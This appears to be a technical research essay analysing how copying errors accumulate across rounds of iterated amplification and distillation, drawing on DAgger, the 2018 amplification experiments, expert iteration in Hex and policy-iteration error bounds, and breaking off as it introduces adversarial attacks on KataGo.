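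The horizon does matter within a single distillation. If an agent departs from the amplified system with probability 0.1% at each token, it has an 18% chance of departing somewhere in a 200-token answer. For questions with one right answer, this adds at most 18 percentage points to the error rate, even if every departure ruins the answer. The bound has only one factor of T because a ruined answer counts as one error, however many bad tokens it contains. Long answers can therefore make δ much larger than the gap per token, but δ grows at most linearly with answer length.

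The amplified system's own work is also a run, since H writes a subquestion, reads the reply and decides what to ask next. In the 2018 experiments, a model that imitated H made most of these decisions. The agent's replies were nearly random early in training and good later, so this model had to keep learning how H would respond to new kinds of reply. Christiano and colleagues therefore kept recording H's decisions with the current agent and updating the model.

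These recordings resemble DAgger data, but H was in control while the researchers made them. They show how H responds to the current agent's replies, but not necessarily how H would recover from a strange subquestion that only the imitating model would write. Full DAgger would let the imitating model run the process and then have H label the steps it reached.

### Subquestions outside the training mix

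Distribution shift, the difference between the inputs an agent was trained on and those it receives in use, occurs across rounds of amplification and distillation as well as in imitation learning. The previous agent may have learned to answer its training questions well, but H chooses what to ask it next, and those questions may differ from the ones in training.

Suppose developers care only about 63-move questions and train the agent only on those. To answer one, H reads one slip and asks the agent for two successive jumps of 31 moves. The agent has never trained on 31-move questions, so its replies are guesses and H's final answer is almost certainly wrong. That answer becomes a training label. More rounds don't help, because the training mix never includes a question that H can answer alone.

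The developers need to add the 31-move questions that H asks, then the 15-move questions that H needs in order to answer those, then the 7-move and 3-move questions. H can answer 3-move questions by reading slips, so the agent can start learning there. It then works up through 7, 15 and 31 moves to 63.

This is why Christiano and colleagues require the training mix to cover every subquestion asked during amplification. Their artificial tasks came with a suitable mix. For realistic tasks, they expect developers to begin with questions that people care about and build a wider mix around them. Developers could adapt DAgger's approach to do this, by recording the subquestions that H actually asks and adding them to the training data.

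The training mix also needs enough rare questions. If every kind of question is at most c times as common among H's subquestions as in the training mix, the agent's average error on subquestions is at most c times its average error in training. In the earlier example, where 63-move questions became a hundred times more common in use, c was 100. If H asks a kind of question that is missing from the training mix, no value of c is large enough, and the training error puts no bound on the average error on subquestions.

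One difficulty with recording subquestions in early rounds is that an agent that replies with nonsense may lead H to ask questions that would never come up with a better agent. DAgger has a similar problem when a poor first learner spends most of its time in situations that a better one would avoid. Ross and colleagues let the expert make some decisions during early data collection, and in the Mario experiment this did slightly better than leaving the learner in full control after the first round. In amplification, H could likewise work from some replies known to be good at first, if developers have a source of them.

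### On-policy distillation

A language model trained only on its teacher's finished answers has no examples of answers that begin with the kinds of mistakes the model itself makes. When it later makes such a mistake early in an answer, it has to continue from text unlike anything the teacher wrote.

*On-policy distillation* applies DAgger's idea to this problem. The student writes an answer, and the teacher gives its probabilities for each next token, given what the student has written so far. Training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's. Each partial answer corresponds to a situation in DAgger, and each token to a decision. Developers usually generate new answers as the student changes, whereas DAgger keeps all the old data.

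Training on a reward also uses the student's own answers, but it may give only one score for a whole answer. On-policy distillation gives a target at every token, so the student can learn where its answer went wrong. When the teacher is a single network that can take the student's text as input, it can produce all 200 targets for a 200-token answer in one pass.

Developers often minimise the KL divergence in the opposite direction here, with the student's and teacher's probabilities swapped in the formula. This mainly penalises the student for writing text to which the teacher gives very low probability, and does less to preserve rare behaviour. In the earlier example of a rare warning, the ordinary KL was about forty times larger for the agent that almost never warned, but the reversed KL was only about 2.6 times larger. On-policy distillation can therefore keep an agent in familiar situations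 and still let a rare but important warning disappear.

DAgger's condition about recovery applies too. A good teacher may correct a mistake in a partial answer if there is room to keep writing. If the agent has to give its conclusion immediately, the first token may already be wrong, with no room left to correct it. A teacher may also carry a mistaken argument through to a mistaken conclusion, and the student then learns to do the same.

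An amplified system produces finished answers instead of token probabilities, so using it as the teacher would take a lot of work. Asking H and the agents how they would continue after each token of a 200-token answer could take 200 consultations. Developers could ask at only a few points, or they could train a network to imitate the amplified system and use that network as the teacher. The network would then be another imperfect copy between the amplified system and the agent.

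### Learning from an expert that changes

DAgger assumes that the expert would give the same advice in every round, but the amplified system changes each time developers replace its agent. Labels from earlier rounds may therefore differ from the answers the current system would give.

This gives the agent another source of error. Suppose the new agent disagrees with its training labels on 1% of questions, and those labels disagree with the current amplified system on 4%. The agent then disagrees with the current system on at most 5%. More training can reduce the 1%, but the 4% shrinks only if developers replace the old labels or outnumber them with newer ones.

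In the box problem, H can't answer eight-move questions reliably until round three, so nearly all the eight-move labels from the first two rounds would be wrong. If developers kept equal numbers of labels from every round, the share of eight-move labels that are wrong would fall from two thirds in round three to 20% in round ten and 2% in round one hundred. Old mistakes fade like this if the expert settles on good answers. Using only the newest labels removes the delay but leaves less data for each round of training.

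The 2018 experiments show that a learner can follow a changing expert on simple tasks. It learned all five problems, at worst modestly more slowly than when trained on correct answers. However, H's way of splitting the questions was correct and didn't change, and only the subanswers improved.

An expert that improves independently of the learner, such as a planning program given more computing time, can stabilize even if the learner performs badly. The amplified system can't, because its subanswers come from an earlier version of the learner. If that version's errors make the amplified system worse, the next agent can match the amplified system closely and still move away from the right answers.

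## How error passes from one round to the next

A loss that is tolerable in one distillation might not be tolerable when repeated a hundred times. *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which covers Christiano's proposals, raises this worry about an agent's intentions. The same worry applies to competence, where arithmetic can largely settle it. Whether the loss of competence becomes intolerable depends more on what H does with the agent's mistakes than on the number of rounds.

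### The error multiplier

Let e_n be the share of questions that the agent A_n gets wrong. Suppose that H needs k subanswers for each question, that the final answer is right only if all k are right, and that H checks none of them. If the agent's errors are independent, all k subanswers are right with probability (1 − e_n)^k. The amplified system's error is then

1 − (1 − e_n)^k ≤ k·e_n

The bound k·e_n holds even if the errors aren't independent, because the chance that at least one subanswer is wrong can't exceed the sum of their separate chances. Training the next agent adds at most the distillation gap δ, so

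e_(n+1) ≤ L·e_n + δ

L is the *error multiplier*, the factor by which amplification scales the agent's error before the next distillation. L is k if H checks nothing, but it can fall below 1 if H catches enough mistakes. The inequality holds only if e_n is the error on the subquestions H asks, which may be harder than the average training question.

Applying the inequality n times gives

e_n ≤ L^n·e_0 + δ(1 + L + L² + … + L^(n−1))

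The latest gap is multiplied by 1, the one before it by L, and the first by L^(n−1). The sum in brackets is (L^n − 1)/(L − 1), or n if L is 1. So the bound grows exponentially if L is above 1, and by δ a round if L is 1. If L is below 1, the contribution of the starting error shrinks toward zero and the bound approaches δ/(1 − L) as the number of rounds grows.

With δ = 1% and e_0 = 0, the bounds are:

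| Round | L = 2 | L = 1 | L = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 3% | 2% | 1.5% |
| 3 | 7% | 3% | 1.75% |
| 4 | 15% | 4% | 1.88% |
| 5 | 31% | 5% | 1.94% |
| 6 | 63% | 6% | 1.97% |

The values in the last column never exceed 2%. The 63% in the first column is somewhat too high. An answer in round six depends on one copying step in that round, two in round five, four in round four, and so on back to 32 in round one, for a total of 63. If each step goes wrong independently 1% of the time and mistakes never cancel, the error is 1 − 0.99^63, or about 47%.

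Mistakes by H add to δ in the formula. If H splits or combines 2% of questions wrongly, the error added per round is 3% instead of 1%, and every entry in the table triples. The ceiling for L = 0.5 becomes 6%, and the bound for L = 2 reaches 93% by round five.

Exponential growth in the error bound is less of a concern when the tasks grow equally fast. In the box problem, H halves the trail, so each round doubles the number of moves the agent can handle, and the fifth agent reaches 63 moves with an error of at most 31δ. H could reduce the multiplier L to 1 by reading one slip and leaving the rest of the trail to the agent, but each round after the first would then add only one move. Reaching 63 moves would take 61 rounds and raise the bound to 61δ, so halving the trail is the better method despite its larger multiplier.

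Amplification becomes a problem when it multiplies the error without adding much ability. Christiano and colleagues would accept ten agents that together do only 10% better than one. This is harmless if H can still answer correctly when any one of the ten is wrong. If H needs all ten to be right, each round multiplies the existing error by 10 (L = 10), and a new 1% gap each round brings the total to 11% after two rounds and more than 100% after three.

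### How small the gap has to be

Suppose developers want the final error to stay below 5%. With L = 0.5, a gap of 2.5% is small enough for any number of rounds. With L = 1, the gap can be 0.83% for six rounds but only 0.25% for twenty. With L = 2, it has to be below 0.08% for six rounds, and for twenty rounds the agent can differ from its teacher on only about one in 21 million questions.

That precision requires more data. *ReDiF* (2025) derives the same sum for a different problem, training a fast image generator to imitate a slow one that builds each picture in several steps. There, L is the largest factor by which one step can increase the difference between two unfinished pictures. If each step's error shrinks with the square root of the number of training examples, which the paper assumes without proof, the number of examples needed grows with the square of the sum. For six rounds with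 L = 2, each round would then need about 4,000 times as many examples as a single round would on its own. If the error is instead inversely proportional to the number of examples, as it was when recorded runs eliminated wrong candidate rules, the factor is 63.

Developers can divide the data unevenly among rounds. With L = 2 and six rounds, the first gap counts 32 times and the last counts once, so extra care reduces the total error most at the start, where the questions are also easiest. With L = 1, developers could keep the total below 5% forever by allowing a gap of 2.5% in round one, half that in round two, and so on. No such schedule works for L = 2 over unlimited rounds, because any gap in round one doubles every round unless developers train on the early questions again in later rounds.

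### Multipliers below 1

*Beyond Self-Consistency* (2026) derives the same kind of recurrence for a model that attempts a question repeatedly. Each attempt turns a wrong answer into a right one with probability f, the fix rate, and a right answer into a wrong one with probability b, the break rate. In terms of error:

next error = (1 − f − b) × current error + b

If each attempt fixes a fraction f of the wrong answers and breaks a fraction b of the right ones, the multiplier on the error is 1 − f − b, and the error settles at b/(f + b). With a fix rate of 30% and a break rate of 5%, the multiplier is 0.65 and the limit is 14.3%. A model that starts at 40% error improves to 31% on its next attempt, but one that starts at 10% worsens to 11.5%. So a multiplier below 1 limits how far the error can grow, but the error can still rise. If a distillation after each attempt adds another percentage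 point of error, the limit rises to 17.1%.

These rates describe repeated work on the same questions. Amplification also moves on to harder questions, where mistakes may be more difficult for an overseer to spot and f may drop.

Learning from a reliable teacher in every round can also bring the multiplier below 1. *Recursive Meta-Distillation* (2026) considers a chain of students, each learning from the last, with no amplification in between. In its example, the error grows by at least a fixed amount every generation, as it does here when L is 1 and no gap cancels another. If every generation also learns from the original teacher, the error is multiplied by a constant β < 1 each time. That bound has no term for new copying mistakes. With a gap of δ in every generation, the error could settle at δ/(1 − β) instead of vanishing.

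Error also need not grow steadily when the original teacher is absent. The paper mentions born-again networks, a series of equal-sized students that improved over generations even though each learned only from the one before it.

Iterated amplification has no original source of correct answers to hard questions, since H can't answer them alone. H can keep the agent accurate only on the simplest questions, which H can answer without help. To keep good behaviour from being lost over a hundred rounds of imitation, the FAQ proposes also training each new agent on the overseer's approval. But the overseer relies on the previous agent's help to decide what to approve, so the approval still depends on earlier rounds.

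L may also depend on how large the error already is, as it does when H compares several copies of the agent. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) trained models on their own labels, with longer problems in each round. In failed runs, wrong labels at one length led to more wrong labels at the next until accuracy collapsed, which the paper calls an *error avalanche*. When the researchers deliberately inserted errors at a particular round, the model withstood them up to a certain level, beyond which its accuracy crashed.

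Such a threshold can arise if L rises with the error, but not if L is constant. Suppose L is 0.5 when the error is below 10% and 2 when it is above, with δ = 1%. An agent with an 8% error rate falls to 5% after one round and 3.5% after two. An agent with a 12% error rate rises to 25% and then 51%. Developers who measured L while errors were rare would have no warning that errors could grow this way.

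### Rounds and recursion depth

In the table of three multipliers, each round moves up to harder questions. If training also returns to the easy questions in every round, the number of rounds matters much less.

Let e(n, d) be the error of A_n on questions of recursion depth d. Depth 0 covers the slips, which H reads without mistakes. Depth 1 covers two or three moves, depth 2 covers four to seven, and so on. With two unchecked subanswers per question,

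e(n+1, d) ≤ 2·e(n, d−1) + δ

The new agent's error at one depth depends on the old agent's error one level below. The old agent's error at the same depth doesn't appear in the formula, because H works out those answers afresh. With δ = 1%, the bounds are:

| After round | 2–3 moves | 4–7 moves | 8–15 moves | 16–31 moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | not learned | not learned | not learned |
| 2 | 1% | 3% | not learned | not learned |
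| 3 | 1% | 3% | 7% | not learned |
| 4 | 1% | 3% | 7% | 15% |
| 100 | 1% | 3% | 7% | 15% |

The last 96 rounds add no error, and further rounds can even remove some. Suppose that in round 101 the developers switch to a better network and the gap falls to 0.1%. The error on two and three moves drops to 0.1% in that round. The error on four to seven moves drops only to 2.1%, because the subanswers still come from the old agent, but it reaches 0.3% in round 102. The improvement extends to one more level each round, and by round 104 the error on 16 to 31 moves is at most 1.5%.

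Suppose instead that the developers train an agent on two and three moves, freeze it, use it to help train a second agent on four to seven moves, freeze that too, and continue upwards. Each round adds one level, so the depth equals the number of rounds. A mistake in the first agent stays there and affects everything built on it. A better network in a later round only copies more accurately the answers that are based on earlier mistakes.

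Evans and colleagues suggest that developers can save computation by not running the slow amplified process on any class of questions the agent already answers perfectly. This is safe if "perfectly" means correctly. If it means that the agent agrees with the amplified system, the two may share mistakes, and developers who skip the process lose the chance to correct them when the subanswers improve.

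Evans and colleagues also propose letting the agent answer when it is confident and having the amplified system answer when it isn't. If this catches four fifths of the agent's departures from its teacher, a gap of 1% falls to 0.2%, and the bound after six rounds with L = 2 falls from 63% to 12.6%. This works only if the agent's confidence matches its accuracy. Evans and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Guo and colleagues in which the confidence of image-recognition networks was unreliable by default, although a simple rescaling helped. Falling back on the amplified system also doesn't reduce inherited error, because that error comes from the amplified system itself.

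### The five tasks of 2018

The experiments by Christiano and colleagues show what happens when a network does return to easy questions. They trained a separate network on each of five tasks. In simplified form, the tasks and the hand-written rules for splitting them were:

| Task | What the agent has to find | How H splits the question | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where a trail of up to 63 moves ends | Ask for two trails of half the length | 7,000 |
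| Sequential assignments | The value of one variable in a list of 64 definitions | Ask for the two variables that define it, then look up the result | 6,000 |
| Wildcard search | The sum of a function over all six-digit binary strings that fit a pattern | Put 0 and then 1 in the first open place, and add the two sums | 10,000 |
| Union find | The one label in a connected group of points | Ask for a point on the way to the label, then for that point's label | 20,000 |
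| Shortest path | The distance between two points in a network of one-way links | Ask for the first step, then for the distance from there | 24,000 |

Each task came in sizes from 8 to 64. Half of the training questions were of the largest size the agent had reached so far, and the other half ranged over smaller sizes too. The researchers used each question and answer about ten times before dropping it from the data, so answers from a weaker stage of training didn't remain there for long.

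All five agents performed nearly as well as networks trained on correct answers. Only a third of the test questions had the full size of 64, and another third had size 8, so the test could have hidden failures on the hardest cases. But Christiano and colleagues report similar maximum accuracies when testing only on the hardest tasks reached so far.

The researchers separate the results by depth only for the permutation task. There, the amplified system was slightly less accurate than the agent one level below, which they attribute to its needing several correct subanswers. This drop is compatible with error doubling at each level (L = 2). If the agent errs on 1% of questions at one depth, the amplified system would then err on 2% at the next. L can't be estimated cleanly from the curves, though, because accuracy also fell each time training moved to larger permutations.

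The tasks probably had different multipliers L, even though each rule uses two main subanswers. In the permutation task, one wrong subanswer always makes the result wrong. In the assignment task, H looks up the result in a table whose entries range from 1 to 8. If those entries are random, a wrong input still leads to the right output one time in eight, so L is at most about 1.75. Over six levels with a 1% gap, the error bound is 37% for L = 1.75, compared with 63% for L = 2.

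The agent in these experiments learned from a team that included the agent itself. If a few unlucky batches of training data made the agent worse for a while, the team's labels would also get worse, which could make the agent worse still. To dampen this loop, the researchers built the team from an average of the agent's parameters over roughly the last 1,000 batches. A common way to compute such an average is to move it a thousandth of the way towards the current parameters after every batch. A disturbance that lasts ten batches then shifts the average by about 1% of the disturbance's size, while a change that lasts 3,000 batches shifts it by almost the full size of the change.

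Early trials suggested that averaging made training more stable. It didn't noticeably slow learning, which is plausible given that each run had between 100,000 and 200,000 batches. Averaging is also common in programs that learn from their own predictions of future reward. It filters out passing errors, but it can't remove a mistake that the agent makes consistently, however much is averaged.

It is uncertain how far these results carry over to harder tasks. The bottom-level questions, such as what is written on a slip, always received correct answers. The program that stood in for H split every question by a sound rule, and Christiano and colleagues say their experiments give no evidence about whether people can do this for interesting real tasks. The hierarchies were also shallow, with five levels in the permutation task. At that depth, even L = 2 leaves a usable agent if δ is a fraction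 of a percent. Most of the splits produced smaller cases of the same problem, whereas a question about a transit system splits into questions about money, geography and fairness, each with its own gap.

### Choosing between two candidates

The full rule for the shortest-path task is more interesting than the simplified one, because it lets H correct the agent. To find the first step from x towards y, H begins by asking the agent that very question. Call the reply z. H then gets a second candidate, w, either by asking the agent again or by picking a random neighbour of x, and checks whether z and w really are neighbours of x. If neither is, H returns a random neighbour. If only one is, H returns that one. If both are, H asks the agent how far each is from the destination and returns the closer. (The printed rule has the distance from z at this point, presumably a slip for y.)

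The network has 64 points and 128 links, so a typical point has two onward links. Suppose one of them starts a shortest path and the other doesn't, and the agent always gives the same reply to the same question. If the agent names the wrong neighbour, H picks a random neighbour as the second candidate half the time, and half of those picks are right. The right step is therefore among H's candidates in a quarter of these cases. If H always recognises it, the error multiplier is 0.75.

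H's judgement depends on the agent's distances, which may be wrong. Let q be the chance that the distances make the worse of two neighbours look better. The fix rate is then (1 − q)/4 and the break rate is q/4. The multiplier is still 0.75, and with distillation the error settles at q + 4δ. For q = 2% and δ = 1%, the error settles at 6%, and an agent that starts by guessing goes from an error of 50% to about 8.5% in ten rounds.

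Replies that aren't neighbours are easier to deal with because H notices every one and replaces it with a random neighbour, which is right half the time.

Under the permutation rule, H never asks the agent the question that H is trying to answer, and never compares the agent's replies with each other. The shortest-path rule is closer to a game-playing program that improves on its first choice of move by looking ahead, a process that has its own error bounds.

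The weak point is q. To find a distance, H asks the agent for the first step, checks that it is a neighbour, asks for the distance from there and adds one. This check catches an impossible step but not a detour, and H has no second distance to compare with the first. Unchecked errors in the distances can therefore accumulate over long paths and raise q, so a multiplier of 0.75 for first steps isn't an upper limit for the whole task. Christiano and colleagues don't report how often the second candidate corrected the agent. The added complexity may be one reason why this task needed the most calls to H.

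### Eight rounds of addition

*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) compared splitting with plain self-training over more rounds, using the addition of two long numbers as the task. In the first method, the model split a long addition problem into blocks of lengths it had already mastered, and the joined block answers became training labels. In the second, the model answered the longer problems directly and trained on those answers, after a filter discarded suspect ones based on their length.

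When each round added two digits, training on labels built from mastered blocks reached 23-digit sums after eight rounds, with at least 97% accuracy at every length. Direct self-training gained at most one digit. Reducing its step to one digit didn't help, since it solved nine-digit sums in the first round and nothing longer after sixteen, for about twice the computing time. Direct self-training works only as far as the model's skill happens to extend beyond its training range, which labels built from mastered blocks don't depend on.

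If the error after eight rounds is at most 3%, the largest possible average gap depends on L. If each label joined one long block to a short one that the model never got wrong, L would be 1 and the gap could average nearly 0.4%. If both blocks were as error-prone as the longest sums of the previous round, L would be 2 and the gap could average only about 0.01%, unless some mistakes disappeared in training, as many did in the last-letter task.

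### Amplifying only once

If every distillation adds error, developers could distill only once, as some critics of iterated amplification have proposed. They would assemble a very large team of models that imitate people, let it work on a question for as long as it needs, and train a single agent on the results. The distillation gap would then enter only once, with no later rounds to carry it forward.

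Consider questions of depth six, with two subanswers per split, no checks and a gap of 1% in each distillation. Developers can distil after every level, after several levels, or only at the end:

| Levels per round | Rounds | Subanswers behind each training answer | Bound on final error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 2 | 63% |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 21% |
| 3 | 2 | 8 | 9% |
| 6 | 1 | 64 | 1% |

Developers can get part of this gain by distilling after every second level, which divides the bound by three but requires twice as many subanswers.

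The 1% in the last row assumes that the team makes no mistakes. A tree of depth six contains 63 decisions about how to split a question and combine the replies. If the models that imitate H get 1% of these decisions wrong, the team's error can reach 63% before any distillation. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) proves a similar bound for a long chain of reasoning steps. The chain succeeds with the desired probability if the error at each step is below the permitted total error divided by the number of steps, even when the steps aren't independent. For 63 decisions and a total of 5%, the limit is 0.08% per decision, the same as the limit on δ for six rounds with L = 2. Repeated checking can reduce each step's error to that level, but only if the model sometimes proposes a sound step and the checks do better than chance.

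A single amplification therefore stops distillation error from accumulating, though reasoning error still accumulates. This approach is most attractive when a model can imitate H's small decisions far more accurately than an agent can imitate whole answers. There is some reason to expect this, since these decisions are simpler and took far fewer examples to teach in the 2018 experiments.

A single deep amplification takes far more computation than repeated rounds. At depth 30, each training answer requires about a billion subanswers, so ten million training answers require about 10^16. Thirty rounds with ten million answers each, at two subanswers per answer, require only 600 million. Supporters of a single amplification reply that a hundred or a thousand imitated researchers may be enough for any task people care about. If so, the tree has only seven to ten levels and the computation is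 feasible. Whether important tasks fit into so small a tree is an open question.

The gap may not stay at 1% either. The FAQ describes a normal round as two steps forward in amplification and one step back in distillation. After a single huge amplification, one network has to learn the whole improvement from a teacher far stronger than itself, so the capacity gap is more likely to cause problems.

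Supporters have also suggested training a model to estimate what large groups of the imitated people would conclude, without running each one. This would take less computation, but a fast model that predicts a slow team's output is itself a distilled agent. Its errors would enter the larger team's answers, and how H handles them would again determine L.

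## Search in games: errors the next round corrects and errors it leaves

In the shortest-path task, H compared two candidate steps and could overrule the agent's first reply. Game-playing programs do the same on a much larger scale. A fast neural network suggests moves, a slow search looks ahead to find better ones, and developers train the network to match the search. The stronger network then guides the next search. This is the same loop as iterated amplification, except that the rules of the game determine who won, so the objective comes from outside the loop.

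### How search overturns a bad move

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) called this method *expert iteration* in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*. The search procedure takes the place of the overseer. The search, with its many calls to the network, is the amplified system, and the network alone is the agent. AlphaZero trains the same way, and *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) describes its search as making several steps of improvement at once. *Dual Policy Iteration* (2018) treats algorithms that pair a fast policy with a slow planner as a general class.

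Anthony and colleagues tested the method on Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid of hexagons and each tries to connect two opposite edges. Their expert was Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates thousands of continuations from the current position and concentrates on the moves that do well. Each simulation starts with the move that has the highest score:

score = average result so far + exploration bonus + 100 × P/(n + 1)

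P is the probability the network gives the move, and n is the number of simulations that have tried it. The exploration bonus is larger for moves the search has rarely tried.

Suppose the network gives move A 90% and move B 10%, but simulations win 40% of the time when they start with A and 60% when they start with B. This example leaves out the exploration bonus to keep the arithmetic short. The network's preference initially adds 90 points to A and 10 to B, so A gets most of the early simulations. These extra points shrink with every simulation, while the difference in win rates remains. B catches up after about 800 simulations. After 10,000 simulations, about 9,550 have started with B and 450 with A.

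Developers then train the next network on these shares, so its target for B is 95.5% instead of 10%. If the network learns this target, it corrects the old mistake without anyone having to notice it. The next search then favours B from the start and can use its simulations to examine what follows.

The Hex experiments also show that a disagreement rate can be a poor measure of playing strength. After training on 100,000 positions, the network's first choice differed from the search's 47.7% of the time. Anthony and colleagues then used DAgger to collect three more batches of 100,000 positions, using positions that the latest network reached. The resulting network won 87 of 162 games against the search it had copied, although the search ran 10,000 simulations per move and the network ran none.

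Another network learned only which move the search chose, not the share of simulations the search gave each move. It matched the search's choice slightly more often but was about 50 Elo points weaker, so it would score about 43% against the network that learned the shares. The shares show which moves are nearly as good as the best one, so a network that learns them can be most accurate in the positions where a mistake does the most harm.

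In the next amplification, the trained network guided the search, which added much more strength than extra computation did. The guided search won 97% of its games against the unguided search, whereas doubling the unguided search's simulations gave a win rate of only 56%. After repeated rounds, the final program beat MoHex 1.0, a former champion Hex program.

### A limit on the eventual loss

The theory behind this loop comes from *policy iteration*, a method from the 1960s for finding the best way to act. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every situation. Its value in a situation is the expected total reward from there on, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γ^t, where the discount γ is between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts 35% as much as an immediate one.

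Policy iteration computes the value of the current policy in every situation. In each situation, it then switches to the action with the highest immediate reward plus γ times the value of what follows. The new policy is never worse than the old one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a problem with finitely many situations and actions has only finitely many policies that assign one fixed action to each situation, so the process must eventually stop, and it does so at an optimal policy.

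Real programs can only estimate values. Suppose every estimate in every round is within ε of the true value. Scherrer (2007), in *Performance Bounds for λ Policy Iteration*, quotes a result from a 1996 book by Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis:

eventual loss ≤ 2γε/(1 − γ)²

The loss is the largest gap in any situation between the best possible value and the policy's value. For γ = 0.9, the bound is 1.8ε/0.01 = 180ε. It doesn't depend on the number of rounds.

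The bound follows from what a single round does:

1. The program rates an action by its immediate reward plus γ times an estimated value, so each rating is off by at most γε. It may overrate one action by γε and underrate another by γε, so the action it picks is at most 2γε worse than the best one.
2. The new policy can make such a mistake at every step. With discounting, these mistakes cost at most 2γε(1 + γ + γ² + …) = 2γε/(1 − γ), or 18ε for γ = 0.9.
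3. The new policy improves on the old one at the current step, so whatever was wrong with the old policy matters only from the next step onwards, where γ discounts it.

Together these give

new loss ≤ γ × old loss + 2γε/(1 − γ)

This has the same form as the earlier formula for error across rounds, with γ as the error multiplier L. For γ = 0.9, each round keeps at most 90% of the previous round's loss and adds at most 18ε, so the total settles at or below 18ε/0.1 = 180ε.

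Old errors fade because γ is below 1. After 22 rounds, less than a tenth of an old error remains. Each round adds one more step of actual reward, which the program's estimates can't distort.

The constant is still large. If the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, the highest total reward at γ = 0.9 is 10, so a guarantee of 180ε is useless unless ε is below about 0.056. At γ = 0.99, the constant is 19,800 and the highest total is 100, so ε has to be below about 0.005 for the guarantee to be useful. One factor of 1/(1 − γ) comes from repeating a small mistake at every step of a run, and the other from errors building up over rounds.

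Scherrer and Lesner (2012), in *On the Use of Non-Stationary Policies for Stationary Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes*, argue that this constant can't be reduced in general, but they offer a way to lower the bound. If the program keeps its recent policies and cycles through them, newest first, the bound can fall to as little as 2γε/(1 − γ), or 18ε instead of 180ε. It also falls to 18ε if the policies stop changing between rounds.

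So far the formula assumes that the new policy always takes the action with the highest rating. A network trained to copy those choices will sometimes miss. Scherrer, Gabillon and colleagues (2012), in *Approximate Modified Policy Iteration*, include this second kind of error and get a limit of

(2γε + ε′)/(1 − γ)²

Here ε′ is a distillation gap measured in reward: the most by which the network's choice can fall short of the best-rated action, according to the current estimates. For γ = 0.9, the limit is 180ε + 100ε′, so a game-playing network must both judge positions accurately and copy the search's choices accurately. Scherrer and colleagues also show that the influence of early rounds shrinks exponentially when both kinds of error are present.

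### When the error is small only on average

These bounds require ε to cover the error in the worst situation, but training reduces the average error over the situations in the training mix. Researchers connect the two with a *concentration coefficient*, C. Each action has some probability of leading to a given situation, and C is the largest ratio, over all actions and situations, of that probability to the situation's share of the training mix. According to results by Munos that Scherrer describes, the bound still holds if C times the average error replaces ε.

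Suppose a problem has a million situations, all equally common in training. The value estimates are perfect except in one situation, where the estimate is off by 1, so the average error is one millionth. If some action always leads to the bad situation, C is a million, and C times the average error is 1, which is no better than the worst case. If chance always spreads an action's results evenly over 1,000 situations, C is 1,000 and the product is 0.001.

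Small average errors are therefore reassuring when chance decides what happens next, but much less so in Go, where each move leads to exactly one position and an opponent chooses half of the moves. An opponent who knows of a position where the error is large can try to steer the game there every time.

Researchers have also defined less demanding *concentrability coefficients*. Scherrer (2014) ranks several of them in *Approximate Policy Iteration Schemes*. Some compare the training mix with every situation that any sequence of policies could reach, and become infinite if the mix omits one. The best one compares the mix only with situations that an optimal policy visits, so it can stay finite when the others are infinite.

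Ordinary approximate policy iteration has no guarantee based on this best coefficient. *Conservative policy iteration* has one, because it mixes only a little of each new policy into the old one, but it may need far more rounds. At ε = 0.01, it can need on the order of 10,000, whereas the ordinary method needs about 5, ignoring factors that depend on γ. Scherrer describes another algorithm that gets nearly the same guarantee in few rounds, but it has to store every policy it produces.

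### How looking further ahead reduces error

A search that looks h steps ahead counts the actual rewards over those steps and uses estimated values only at the end, discounted by γ^h. An error of ε in those estimates therefore changes the rating of the first move by at most γ^h·ε. *Beyond the One-Step Greedy Approach in Reinforcement Learning* (Efroni, Dalal and colleagues, 2018) gave the first careful analysis of policy iteration with this kind of lookahead and proved that it converges.

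Repeating the derivation above for h steps gives a limit of 2γ^h·ε/((1 − γ)(1 − γ^h)). For γ = 0.9:

| Steps of lookahead | Share of the old loss that remains after a round | Limit on the eventual loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 180ε |
| 2 | 81% | 85ε |
| 5 | 59% | 29ε |
| 10 | 35% | 11ε |
| 20 | 12% | 2.8ε |

Deeper search removes more of the old loss and adds less new error, but *Policy Mirror Descent with Lookahead* (2024) points out that each round also takes more computation. The table is for a search that considers every possible sequence of actions. Go has about 47 million possible sequences for the first three moves alone. Practical programs follow only the sequences that look promising, so the guarantee doesn't cover errors in the sequences they skip.

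Whether errors shrink also depends on how the program uses the search results. Efroni, Dalal and colleagues (2018), in *How to Combine Tree-Search Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, criticise the common practice of using search to choose better moves but not to improve the value estimates, and show that it may never converge. If the program instead updates its values with the return along the best path in the tree, each round shrinks the remaining error by a factor of γ^h.

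Lookahead has a drawback when the network copies the search only part of the time. *Multiple-Step Greedy Policies in Online and Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Efroni, Dalal and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a walker in front of a tightrope. Suppose crossing earns 1, falling loses 2, and staying on the ground earns nothing. The old policy always hesitates, so it never climbs up. A search that looks far enough ahead finds the better plan of climbing up and walking across.

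Suppose the new policy follows the search half the time and hesitates the other half, independently at each step. It climbs up half the time, and in half of those cases it hesitates on the rope and falls. The expected result is 0.5 × (0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2) = −0.25, which is worse than never climbing. Climbing is better than never climbing only if the new policy follows the search more than two thirds of the time.

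Efroni and colleagues prove that any partial switch to a plan found by looking several steps ahead can make performance worse in some problem. With one step of lookahead, a partial switch is safe. A one-step search would first learn to keep walking once on the rope, and learn to climb up only in a later round. Developers therefore have a reason to distil small improvements, because a plan that depends on several correct steps can fail if the network has learned only some of them.

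### Beating a superhuman Go program

By 2022, this kind of training had produced Go programs far stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program. KataGo's network has one output that suggests moves and another that estimates the chance of winning. The network trains on games KataGo plays against itself, learning to copy the search's choices and predict each game's winner.

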